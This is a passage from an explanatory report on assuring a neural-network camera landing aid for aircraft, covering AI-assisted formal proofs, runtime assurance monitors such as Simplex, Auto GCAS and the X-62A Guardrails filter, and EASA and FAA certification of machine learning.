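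Researchers can also replace the camera with a model of it. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, one team joined the steering network to a second network that generates the camera images. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then cover whole ranges of positions, but only for images that the second network can generate. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses the geometry of a camera to calculate how a runway's lines would appear during landing. This defines the input set exactly for an idealised runway, without worn paint, glare or a wet surface. These methods prove more than a pixel-by-pixel guarantee does, but someone still has to show by testing that the model's output resembles a real camera's images.

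### Proofs written by AI

Proving conventional software correct has become much faster and easier since 2025. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with AI. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

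Progress on seL4 is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the project. The earlier best was 27.06 percent, on a different selection of theorems. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* lists 77.6 percent for a method from March 2026 but only 5.6 percent for the system that set the earlier record, so the figures are not directly comparable. In all these tests, the models had access to the kernel's existing specification and definitions.

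A much larger project followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers worked with the company Theorem, and the proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proofs, although length is a poor measure of what a proof achieves.

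OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the project, reports that the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

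A proof assistant checks such a proof, so people have to trust the proof assistant but not the AI that wrote the proof. In 2026, AI agents found flaws in the part of the proof assistant Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's creator describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now includes four additional checkers, and a developer can run a proof through all of them, so an error would have to get past several independently built programs. Claude wrote one of the checkers and proved it consistent, under close human supervision.

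### The specification problem

As proofs have become easier to produce, choosing the right thing to prove has become more important. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the 123 libraries support their point. "The program never crashes" is a useful property of almost any software, and the fuzz tests supplied a ready-made starting point, but this property does not define what each library should compute. Claude could prove more about the compression code in the Linux kernel because a published standard defines the correct result.

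No such standard exists for most of the landing aid. An AI system could probably prove within hours that the warning starts after five missed images, but the proof would be just as valid if the safe limit were three. Likewise, it would have been possible to prove that the software of the Airbus A320 at Warsaw met its requirements.

People also have to read the formal statements and confirm that they mean what the engineers intended. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require an audit of a thousand lines of Lean, though the engineers found this much easier than checking every argument by hand. Xena's 2026 mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* recommends several tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, even when Lean has accepted it.

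For the landing aid, proofs that take little effort are most useful in the software around the network. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design in which conventional algorithms track the runway's corners from one picture to the next and calculate the aircraft's position. Engineers can specify that calculation exactly and could prove, for example, that a corner error of two pixels never shifts the calculated position by more than a stated distance. They could also prove that a simple monitor always acts when its limit is reached. They would still need to test whether the network keeps its errors within two pixels on a wet runway at dusk.

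## Runtime monitors that limit what an autonomous system can do

No practical test or proof can show that the landing aid's neural network will find every runway. Its developer can instead thoroughly verify a runtime monitor that can overrule the network, an approach called runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety argument then depends on the monitor and not on the controller, so a developer can retrain a network without verifying the monitor again. They add that the method is meant to increase confidence in a controller, and that developers still need some reason to trust the controller on its own.

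### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), dates from the 1990s. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft and checks whether the aircraft would still be safe there.
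3. If so, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch connects a backup controller.
4. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as a climb or a level turn.

The complex controller can contain any number of faults as long as the monitor, switch and backup work. Engineers can develop and verify those three parts with methods that suit conventional software, including DO-178C and mathematical proof.

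The standards organisation ASTM applies this design to aircraft in its standard F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft but allows its use on crewed ones. The standard adds an input manager to the design, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees. A safety assessment sets the assurance level that the trusted parts must meet, which would probably be level A for the landing aid.

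F3269 also restricts the conditions in which a developer may rely on the design. The developer works out the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a backup can recover from it. The system may operate only in conditions where both are possible.

### When to hand over

The monitor must act before the aircraft breaks a limit, because recovery may be impossible by then. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but which no brakes could stop in time. They therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states (combinations of position, speed and so on) from which the vehicle can avoid breaking any limit in future.

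The switching rule is to hand over while the backup can still keep the aircraft inside its safe set. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this as a formula, which in words is

command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's command.

The monitor blocks any command from the complex controller that would take the aircraft out of the safe set. The backup then takes over from a state in which it can still keep the aircraft safe. Because this holds at every step, an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays safe for the whole flight, provided the monitor's model of the aircraft's motion is accurate.

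Engineers can calculate the safe set before flight, which leaves little work for the onboard computer. The full calculation may be intractable for a complex aircraft, so they often use a smaller region, which makes the backup take over sooner than necessary. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a level circle. This method handles complex aircraft and changing surroundings better, but it needs more computing and an accurate forecast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off between computing time and excessive caution in current designs.

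Near the boundary, control may also switch rapidly back and forth. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a clear path ahead.

### A simplified pull-up

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at speed v. After the monitor acts, a delay d passes before the aircraft responds. It then accelerates upwards at a constant rate a until it stops descending. The height it loses is

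vd + v² ÷ 2a.

At a descent rate of 30 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second and an upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, this comes to

30 + 45 = 75 metres.

The monitor must therefore act above 75 metres, plus a margin for errors in the measured height and speed and in the terrain data. At 60 metres per second, the height loss is 60 + 180 = 240 metres. Each extra second of delay adds 30 metres at the original speed. ASTM requires developers to account for every such delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

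### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The unproved controller is the human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

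The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

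The designers worked hard to prevent nuisance activations. Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering, and preventing collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

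To decide what counts as a nuisance activation, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and to start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. In the simplified pull-up at 30 metres per second, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 45 metres, so the monitor should act between 120 and 75 metres.

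The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said on 2 December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which covers Israel's plan to install the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals, while the Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will add it to two more jet types.

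These counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent, so they do not give a detection rate. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Failing to prevent one death in 50 is very good for a safeguard on aircraft the Air Force would fly anyway, because every death it prevents is a gain. It would not be good enough to justify using an unproved controller. In the landing aid's safety case, the monitor can miss only one error in 10,000, which is 200 times stricter.

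### Flight tests of learned controllers

In late 2022 the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA let machine-learning controllers fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) reports that four teams supplied algorithms. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's monitor was proven in the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board, who is the final backup.

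The engineers changed the controllers but not this monitor. The U.S. Air Force says the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Even if they had not needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the intervention rate could still be as high as about 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence.

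Recent tests have given the controllers harder tasks. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* describes missile-evasion manoeuvres, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) reports that in April an AI agent used live infrared data to steer and completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. A parallel programme tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not state how often those rules intervened. D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the Air Force and DARPA are testing other AI-capable F-16s under human supervision.

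A safety trip removes all control from the experimental system at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends the two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = exp(−βh).

Here h measures the distance from the edge of the safe set, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. At the edge, h is 0, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. At h = 3 ÷ β, the backup contributes about 5 percent.

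Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft within the height and position limits. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the team's simplified model. The aircraft also bounced mildly when the pilot pushed against a height limit, and Guardrails acted earlier than necessary near the lower height limit.

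The flights showed that the filter can restrain a determined human, but a neural network may fail in other ways. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test with three layers of protection around a network: a filter, the aircraft's safety trips and a safety pilot.

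### A cross-check for the landing aid

The landing aid's monitor can compare the network's estimate with independent position data. A satellite receiver gives the aircraft's position and a database gives the runway's, and the difference between them is a second estimate of where the aircraft is relative to the runway. If the two estimates differ by more than a set limit, the switch disconnects the aid, a warning sounds and the autopilot climbs away. Unlike the monitor that Dario and colleagues built, this one checks the network's estimate as well as the aircraft's position.

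It is hard to choose the limit. Suppose the network's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 3 metres and the receiver's have one of 4 metres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 4²) = 5 metres.

Suppose also that the monitor makes one check a second during an 80-second approach. A network error of 20 metres would put the aircraft close to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The table compares three limits:

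| Largest difference allowed | Landings with a false alarm | Chance that a single check misses a 20-metre error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 1 in 5 | 16% |
| 20 metres | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 25 metres | 1 in 22,000 | 84% |

None of these limits is acceptable. Satellite errors change slowly, so successive checks tend to make the same mistake, and repeating the check helps much less than using more accurate data. If both sources were twice as accurate, a limit of 12.5 metres would cause a false alarm on one landing in 22,000, and a single check would miss a 20-metre error about once in 740 times.

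Close to the ground, then, the monitor needs to be about as accurate as the aid itself. Even with satellite data that accurate, the aircraft still needs a camera, because a single source can be wrong without any sign of it, whereas a disagreement between two sources shows that at least one is wrong.

### Where the method fails

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only when the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can correct it.

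Sometimes no safe backup exists. An airliner on a 3-degree approach at 140 knots descends at about 3.8 metres per second. If it takes 2 seconds to respond and then accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared, it loses about 11 metres before it starts to climb. At the near end of the aid's domain, 150 metres from the aiming point, the airliner is about 8 metres up, so for roughly the last second before that point it can't climb away without touching the ground. It could touch the runway briefly and then climb, unless the aid has steered it off to one side. Under ASTM's rule the monitor doesn't cover this stretch, so the developer would have to end the aid's domain higher up or find other evidence that the network is safe there.

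A monitor that receives faulty data can cause an accident by intervening, much as the flight-control software did in the 737 MAX crashes. Auto GCAS includes hardware and software checks to guard against this, because a navigation failure could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground.

A monitor can also miss an error when it and the network rely on the same sensor. Suppose the landing aid uses the satellite position to choose which part of the picture to search for a runway. Radio interference could then shift both the network's estimate and the monitor's in the same direction, so the two would agree. If 1 percent of the network's errors arose this way, the monitor would miss at least that share, which is 100 times the allowed rate.

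False alarms may lead crews to switch the monitor off. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that, during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false "fly-up" would probably have this effect. The risk is particularly high for the landing aid because real errors are so rare. If the network is wrong on one landing in 100,000, a monitor with a false alarm on one landing in 22,000 gives four or five false alarms for every real one. With a false alarm on one landing in 200, it gives 500. If crews switched the monitor off on only one landing in 1,000, it would miss at least one error in 1,000, ten times the allowed rate.

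Unfamiliar inputs, such as a snow-covered runway when the training images contained no snow, are the hardest problem. The cross-check can detect an error only after the network has made it, and developers would like to reject a misleading picture earlier. The network's own confidence is a poor guide, because it can be high even for a picture unlike any in the training data. A monitor can instead measure how far the network's internal values for a new picture lie from those for the training images, or how much the answers of several trained networks differ. It rejects the picture if the measurement passes a threshold.

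Researchers often measure such detectors by the share of unfamiliar pictures they reject while accepting 95 percent of familiar ones. A high score would not make a detector usable in the landing aid, because with 80 independent checks per approach, rejecting 5 percent of familiar pictures would cause a false alarm on 98 percent of landings. A more lenient threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar pictures through.

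The measured rate also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the researchers chose. A detector that rejects every picture of snow may accept one of smoke. As with provoked errors, the developer would need a reason to believe that the test pictures resemble the unfamiliar ones the network will receive in service.

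## Certifying machine learning in aircraft

A monitor limits the harm that the landing aid's neural network can do, but the developer still needs evidence about the network itself. Aviation has no finished standard for producing that evidence. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee to draft one. The committee began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which examines the existing standards and is numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE.

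### What existing standards lack

DO-178C's rules on tracing and test coverage reveal little about a neural network because part of its design comes from training data rather than written requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the committee's other concerns. All three work for companies that make aircraft or aircraft equipment.

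A network's behaviour depends on its training images, but existing standards have no criteria for judging whether a set of images is complete, correct and representative. Unintended behaviour is also harder to find, because an error such as mistaking a taxiway for a runway does not come from a separate piece of code. Engineers normally analyse failures by listing the ways a part can go wrong and following the effects of each, but they may be unable to make that list for a network, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024).

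The network's output is a statistical estimate, which the conventional software around it has to handle. The code that calculates the landing aid's position receives estimates of four corners that are usually within a pixel or two of the correct positions but occasionally far off. Developers also train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a much smaller one in the aircraft, where its outputs may differ slightly.

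### From requirements to a network on board

The committee's planned standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, describes a development process meant to fill these gaps. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. For the landing aid, this includes the code that shrinks each camera picture before the network receives it, because an error there would move every corner.

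Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They turn the aircraft's requirements into more detailed ones and then into code down the left side, and test the code, the system and the aircraft up the right side. The new process adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

The usual hazard assessment presents an immediate obstacle for the landing aid. Wrong guidance without a warning would be catastrophic, so the aid needs assurance level A, but the draft standard covers only level C and below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA. Existing guidelines for whole systems can allow a lower level for one of two independent parts if both would have to fail to cause the catastrophe, so the developer could propose a level A monitor and a level C network. EASA would want proof of that independence and, according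 to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not lower the level merely because a network is one part of a larger system. The argument also fails wherever the aircraft is too low to climb away. The developer might still win the authority's agreement by making the aid hand over to the pilot at a safe height.

The developer then has to turn the operational design domain into data requirements. They might divide each of the six numbers that define the landing cone into three bands, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Adding three positions of the sun and a dry or wet runway raises this to 4,374. At thirty images per combination, the dataset would need about 131,000 images, before allowing for differences between airports. The developer can then check the dataset against the requirements to find combinations with too few images and images outside the domain.

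Each image needs a label giving the true position of the runway's corners, and labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. At 140 knots an aircraft moves about 7 metres in a tenth of a second. If the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the navigation system's, every label calculated from the aircraft's position is off by that distance. A network trained on these labels will learn the error, and a test that uses labels from the same equipment will not reveal it. The developer therefore needs at least some test labels from an independent source, such as corners that people have marked by hand.

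The developer divides the images into three sets, using the training set to adjust the network's weights and the tuning set to choose between designs. Engineers call the tuning set the validation set, but it is not used to validate requirements. The test set stays unused until the end. Dividing the images by airport is safer than dividing them at random, because a random split can put neighbouring frames from one approach in both the training and test sets. These frames are nearly identical, so they can inflate the network's test score.

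During training, the developer records the data, settings and software that produced each version of the network, so that engineers can later trace a fault to its cause. EASA requires the developer to qualify the training tools only if the safety argument relies on them. It prefers the argument to rest on the frozen network, which assessors can test directly. To verify the trained network, the developer uses the test set to check its accuracy in each part of the domain and its resistance to noise and other small disturbances. Proofs about small changes to an image can help show this resistance.

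Further checks compare the trained network with the version on board. To fit the aircraft's computer, developers may store each weight with fewer digits, and the resulting rounding can move a corner. For a simple camera,

distance = focal length × runway width ÷ width in the image.

With a camera focal length of 3,500 pixels, a 45-metre-wide runway appears about 28 pixels wide from 5,600 metres away. If rounding makes the estimated width one pixel too narrow, the calculated distance is about 200 metres too long. At 1,000 metres, the same error adds only about 6 metres. EASA requires evidence that converting the network has not degraded its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can't establish this by checking the software and hardware separately, so engineers have to compare the original network with the converted one after integration. If the processor were changed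 later, they would have to analyse which checks to repeat.

### Estimating errors on new images

A network can do very well on its training images by, in effect, memorising them. Generalisation is its ability to do well on images it has not met, and one of EASA's objectives asks for a limit, in numbers, on how much worse it may do there. The simplest method uses n independent test images. With confidence 1 − δ,

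true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n].

Suppose the network makes an error when it places a corner more than two pixels from its true position. For 10,000 test images and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the added term is 1.2 percentage points. A network that makes errors on 0.5 percent of the test images could therefore have a true error rate as high as 1.7 percent.

This formula assumes that the test set had no influence on the network. If the developer tests 1,000 versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score may be partly due to luck. Replacing 1 ÷ δ with 1,000 ÷ δ in the formula accounts for this and raises the added term to 2.2 points.

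Theorists can also derive a limit from the training images alone. Training selects one network from all those it could have produced, so the formula must allow for the chance that any of them did well on the training images by luck. If there are N possible networks, 1 ÷ δ becomes N ÷ δ. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has N = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With 100,000 training images, the added term is more than 500 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Reducing it to one point would take about 28 billion images. Sharper versions of this method exist, but a separate test set usually gives a tighter limit. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, that looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives for learned systems.

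Even a valid limit leaves much uncertain. If the 10,000 test images come from only 100 approaches, errors may cluster within an approach. In the worst case, there are only 100 independent results, and the added term is 12 percentage points. To make a claim about airports not in the data, the developer should arguably count airports rather than approaches, and there may be even fewer airports.

The estimate also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose the network is wrong on 0.1 percent of images of dry runways and 2 percent of wet ones. If wet runways make up 5 percent of the test images, the overall error rate is about 0.2 percent. An airline whose runways are wet on 30 percent of landings would have an error rate of 0.67 percent with the same network. Because the limit describes an average, a network could also stay within it and still fail every time at one particular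 airport.

These limits help explain why regulators have begun with less critical functions. Supporting the limit for a major failure condition (level C) takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, while supporting the limit for a hazardous one (level B) takes 30 million. The regulators' ceiling is close to the point where testing becomes impractical, although they did not derive it from this calculation.

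### EASA's levels and human oversight

EASA sorts AI applications into three levels by how they divide work between people and machines. At Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a cruising altitude. Level 2 is human–AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. Each level has two sublevels, A and B. The landing aid would probably be at Level 2, because the autopilot acts on the network's output while a pilot supervises. It would be at Level 1 if it only drew the runway's outline on a display.

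These levels are separate from the software assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 display can still be highly critical if pilots rely on it close to the ground.

EASA's 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities defines human oversight as "a clear and workable human role", including a defined responsibility. EASA also requires explainability, which it defines as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and investigators need enough detail to find the cause of an error, while pilots need much less but need it immediately.

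A pilot with 80 seconds to land would have little use for a chart of which pixels influenced the landing aid's network. Drawing the network's outline of the runway over the camera picture would be more helpful. The pilot could then tell at a glance if the network had outlined a taxiway instead, but would find it much harder to notice a corner a few pixels out of place.

EASA expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain a network's internal logic. It also wants systems to record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigations.

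### The concept papers and NPA 2025-07

EASA first published these requirements in concept papers, which guide early applicants but are not binding. Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA turns the guidance into special conditions and other requirements for specific projects.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report two restrictions on the first applications. The learned component may not contain items at assurance level A or B, and its developer must use offline supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples before installation. This excludes systems that learn in service. EASA's proposed Issue 03 extends the technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

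Binding requirements are still in preparation. EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list related rules on subjects from pilots' licences and air traffic control to aerodromes.

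The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning, generative AI and hybrid systems for later, and that EASA gave the public three months to comment. In EASA's November 2025 presentation, some objectives apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2, so an advisory tool would face fewer requirements than the landing aid.

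EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. It was moving towards these domain-specific requirements in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report from an event in Cologne where companies demonstrated AI for cockpits and certification work.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. In its roadmap, it assumes that existing regulations are adequate for learned systems, because those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function safely whatever technology it contains. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. The FAA planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

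The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A learned system can be assured before use and again whenever the developer updates it, but nobody can assess every version of a learning system. If the landing aid adjusted its weights after every landing, 300,000 faultless landings would be evidence about networks that no longer existed. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification, and treats them as a subject for research. In 2024 it thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

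Until then, the FAA wants companies to gain experience with less critical functions. This would work well for the landing aid if the developer first sold it as a display, because landings with the display would test the same network on the same task and could provide the 300,000 faultless landings needed for the aid's safety case. Experience with an unrelated function, such as choosing a cruising altitude, would teach engineers and regulators how to handle the paperwork but almost nothing about runway recognition.

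The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge. The term comes from its work with NASA on general properties that any safe system should have, and it means that whatever a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. In the roadmap, the FAA also asks why a system with a runtime monitor shouldn't use its backup all the time, if the backup can guarantee safety. The landing aid can't do this because its backup can climb away from the runway but cannot land.

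EASA and the FAA also describe the human role differently. EASA writes of human–AI teaming, whereas the FAA insists on treating AI as an algorithm or computer and states that it "cannot be a copilot". The FAA is concerned that describing software as a colleague confuses people about who is responsible. A pilot cannot reason with the landing aid, and its designer remains responsible for its errors.

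### The unfinished standard

Neither authority can yet point applicants to an agreed industry standard. In August 2025 the SAE and EUROCAE committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its draft of ED-324/ARP6983, which it aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples for mid-2027.

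The table compares what the draft and the two authorities allow at first:

| | EASA, first applications | FAA, first projects | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest assurance level for the learned part | C | No fixed ceiling, but starts with low levels such as D | C |
| Training | Supervised, before installation | Before installation | Supervised, before installation |
| Learning in service | Excluded | Left to research | Excluded |
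| Human supervision | Specific requirements | Existing human-factors rules, unless AI adds new risks | Outside its scope |

Publishing the draft may not settle every question. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how people develop a network rather than the network they install. The FAA wants evidence of six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

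The National Research Council made a similar argument in 2007. The FAA is right to want direct measurements, but nearly all of them depend on data that the developer chose and labelled. A clock error in the labels would distort both the measured precision and the expected error, and only a check on how people collected the data would expose it. An applicant would therefore need both direct measurements and evidence of how the data was collected.

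EASA worried most that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. If the two authorities set different requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers have a stake in the matter, warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

### Learned functions seeking approval

The most advanced American example in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account is a neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot at assurance level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed in an approved issue paper on how to show compliance. Such an agreement settles which evidence the FAA will accept but does not by itself permit anyone to install the product.

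This network is also much easier to check than the landing aid's. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can run that algorithm on any input and compare the answers. They can't check the landing aid's network this way, because no algorithm can provide the correct answer for every picture of a runway.

In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to EASA under its concept papers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify these technologies with confidence.

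Regulators may have already accepted machine learning in a critical system, depending on how the term is defined. The FAA's roadmap describes the collision-avoidance system ACAS X as using risk models developed through machine learning. But ACAS X uses a fixed decision table, which a computer calculated by optimising against a model of aircraft encounters. This differs from a neural network that has to interpret camera images.

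Manufacturers have a strong reason to pursue camera-based landing. Acubed, an Airbus research centre, reports that Airbus airliners use nearly 4,000 airports, and that fewer than 100 of these have the most capable kind of instrument landing system, which allows automatic landings in very low visibility.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland already lands aircraft at airports without such equipment, and it has done so in an emergency. The avionics company Garmin designed it for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, three types of aircraft were certified with it in 2020. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, flies there by satellite navigation, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

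The available evidence indicates that Autoland does not use machine learning to fly or to choose an airport. In *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Garmin's engineers told the magazine Plane & Pilot that they had studied how pilots choose an airport and written algorithms that give different weights to factors such as weather. The software also contains complex decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. The Air Current calls the system deterministic and its method of choosing an airport explainable. Being deterministic does not by itself rule out machine learning, because a frozen neural network also gives the same output each time for the same input. The engineers' account is stronger evidence, although neither article quotes Garmin as ruling out machine learning.

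Approval of Garmin's Autoland depended on how people would use it. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a reliability target of one in a billion would have made the system too expensive for small aircraft. Garmin argued that if the only pilot is incapacitated, the flight will probably end in disaster without Autoland. The FAA and EASA generally accepted this and relaxed some requirements, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which. Garmin still had to complete extensive flight tests and an analysis of possible failures.

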